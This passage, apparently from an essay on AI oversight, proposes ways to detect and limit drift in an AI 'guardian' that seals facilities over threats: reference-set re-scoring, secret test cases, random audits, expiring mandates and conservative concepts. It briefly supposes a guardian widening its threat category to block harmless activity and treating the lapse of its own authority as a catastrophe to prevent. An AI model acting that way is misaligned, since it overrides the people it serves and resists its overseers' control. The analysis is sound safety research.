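SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their safety frameworks within 30 days. That should reveal a new threshold, but it might not reveal a change in the scores, because a company can retrain the model that produces them without changing the written framework.

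### Scoring old cases again

Developers can detect a change in the scores by running every new version on a reference set and comparing the results with the original ratings. Weidener and colleagues' comparison of three versions of Claude Opus is good evidence that this method works on language models.

The set of incidents that overseers check has to be large or well chosen. Suppose they draw 100 incidents at random from the year's 10,000 and find that none has crossed the threshold for intervention. They can then rule out, with 95% confidence, only a change that affects more than about 3% of incidents, or about 300 a year. The check could therefore miss a rise in interventions from 20 a year to 200.

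Checking a hundred of the 180 incidents rated 5 or 6 would be a far more sensitive test. If none of the hundred had crossed the line, it would be unlikely that more than about five of the 180 had. But near misses alone wouldn't reveal whether the guardian had begun to treat disputed elections as catastrophes, so the overseers would also need to include a broad range of incidents that ought to rate a 1 or a 2.

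Developers could invalidate the test, even by accident, by training the guardian on the same cases. It would then judge those cases as before while its judgments of other cases drifted. To prevent this, an outside body could keep some of the test cases secret. The recommendations from the Governor of California would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and those testers could hold the secret cases.

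Old labels can also become wrong. If hospitals lose the ability to contain a virus, a freezer failure that deserved a 5 may now deserve a 7. Overseers would have to decide whether the new rating was a correction, for instance by checking whether such incidents now lead to catastrophe more often. They should keep the original label beside the new one. Otherwise, individually reasonable revisions could make the reference set drift along with the guardian.

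### Checking what the guardian stopped

Reference sets cover old cases, so overseers would also need to investigate a random sample of the guardian's recent interventions. Learning the facts of these cases would give reviewers some of the feedback that a successful intervention usually hides. Since feedback can reverse the effect of rarity on people's judgments, it might also keep reviewers from widening their own standards.

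Counting harmless cases wouldn't be enough, because even a guardian that works properly mostly stops harmless incidents. A drifted guardian blocks 180 extra incidents each year. If those incidents deserve a 5, about one every five or six years would have ended in catastrophe, compared with nearly two a year if they deserve a 7. Even reviewers with perfect hindsight would need two or three years of cases to tell with much confidence which score is right.

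They could learn more quickly from the steps that come before a catastrophe. Suppose the guardian's estimates imply that the samples will have thawed in 22 of every 100 freezer failures. If inspectors enter 100 laboratories sealed after such failures and find thawed samples in only ten, the estimate is almost certainly too high. This works only for steps that had already happened when the guardian intervened. Inspectors can't observe whether health officials would have contained an outbreak that never began, so an inflated estimate for that step could go uncorrected through many reviews.

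The sample must be random, and someone other than the guardian must draw it. If the guardian chose the cases, or if reviewers looked only at cases that led to complaints, the results wouldn't represent all of its interventions.

### Letting the authority expire

People could also give the guardian its authority for a fixed period, such as two years, after which it would lapse unless renewed. Compared with a permanent mandate, this would shift the burden of winning the argument from those who want to narrow a widened category to those who want to keep it.

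Under SB 53's weaker rule, a large developer must review its safety framework at least once a year, but the framework stays in force if the review changes nothing. A legislature could likewise approve a guardian's renewal every two years as a formality.

Even a careful legislature would find it hard to decide whether to renew the mandate, because two years without a catastrophe could mean that the guardian had prevented several or that it had sealed 400 harmless buildings. Legislators might also expect more blame for a catastrophe after the mandate lapsed than for any number of unnecessary closures, which would give them a reason to renew it whatever the evidence showed.

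Splitting the renewal vote might help. The legislature could renew the guardian's authority over incidents that the original version would have rated 7 or higher, and vote separately on any that only the newer version rated that high. Legislators would then have to consider the widening directly instead of choosing between a drifted guardian and no guardian. None of the experiments on changing categories tested renewal, so the case for it rests on reasoning about incentives. Renewal would fail if the guardian could treat the expiry of its own powers as a catastrophe to prevent.

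### Narrow concepts of "safe" and "threat"

Developers might also try to train the guardian to learn a narrow category from the start. Taylor and colleagues (2016) call this the problem of conservative concepts. Their example is an AI that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and has to make more screwdrivers. If it learned the simplest rule that separated the two groups, it might produce extremely tiny screwdrivers, which fit the rule and are cheap to make. If it learned the narrowest possible rule, it would accept only the 10,000 screwdrivers it had already seen and couldn't make any new ones. The researchers want a rule between these two that leads to fairly ordinary screwdrivers. Arbital's *AI alignment* uses burritos to illustrate the same idea, which it describes as drawing a fairly simple boundary around the examples that lets in as few other things as possible.

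For a guardian, the effect depends on whether its concept of a threat or its concept of harmlessness is narrow. Suppose that of the year's 10,000 incidents, 9,000 closely resemble known harmless cases, 20 closely resemble known threats, and 980 resemble neither.

| Concept that designers make narrow | Incidents the guardian acts on | Incidents it leaves alone | Incidents it refers to people |
|---|---|---|---|
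| "Threat" | 20 | 9,980 | 0 |
| "Safe" | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0 |
| Both | 20 | 9,000 | 980 |

If a guardian treats everything outside a narrow concept of "safe" as a threat, its concept of "threat" becomes wide. Well-meaning designers could easily make this mistake, because "allow only what is clearly safe" sounds like a cautious rule. The rule does help prevent accidents, but it gives the guardian fifty times as many occasions to use its power as the narrow concept of "threat" does. A guardian with the narrow concept of "threat", however, would probably miss a new kind of weapon, which would be among the 980 incidents it left alone.

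Making both concepts narrow avoids these results, but the guardian then refers about 19 cases a week to people. They could handle that many, though they might begin to approve closures by habit. Some cases would also be too urgent to wait for an answer, so the designers would still have to choose what the guardian did in the meantime. If it sealed the building until somebody answered, slow replies would restore most of the effect of the wide category.

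Taylor and colleagues discuss a way to find the unclear cases: the system keeps every hypothesis that fits its examples and refers a case to a person whenever those hypotheses conflict. If every threat in its training involved both a virus and a broken freezer, it might keep one hypothesis that viruses are dangerous and another that broken freezers are. It would then refer a broken freezer full of ice cream to a person, because the two hypotheses conflict. In principle, such a learner can avoid critical errors while referring only a limited number of cases. But the guarantee holds only if one of its hypotheses is right, and in 2016 researchers had efficient versions only for simple sets of hypotheses.

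The researchers were also unsure what would count as a reasonable conservative concept, or whether the term refers to a single kind of thing. They were mainly concerned with an AI that makes objects and might exploit odd cases at the edge of a rule. A guardian mostly has to recognise cases it did not create, and some may involve weapons that people have deliberately made to look unlike any earlier one.

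A conservative concept gives little protection against drift if each version of the guardian learns it afresh. The boundary stays close to the examples, so if those include freezer failures that an earlier version wrongly sealed, the new boundary will too. Mixing the original data into every round of training would help, if people labelled it carefully before the guardian began to influence them.
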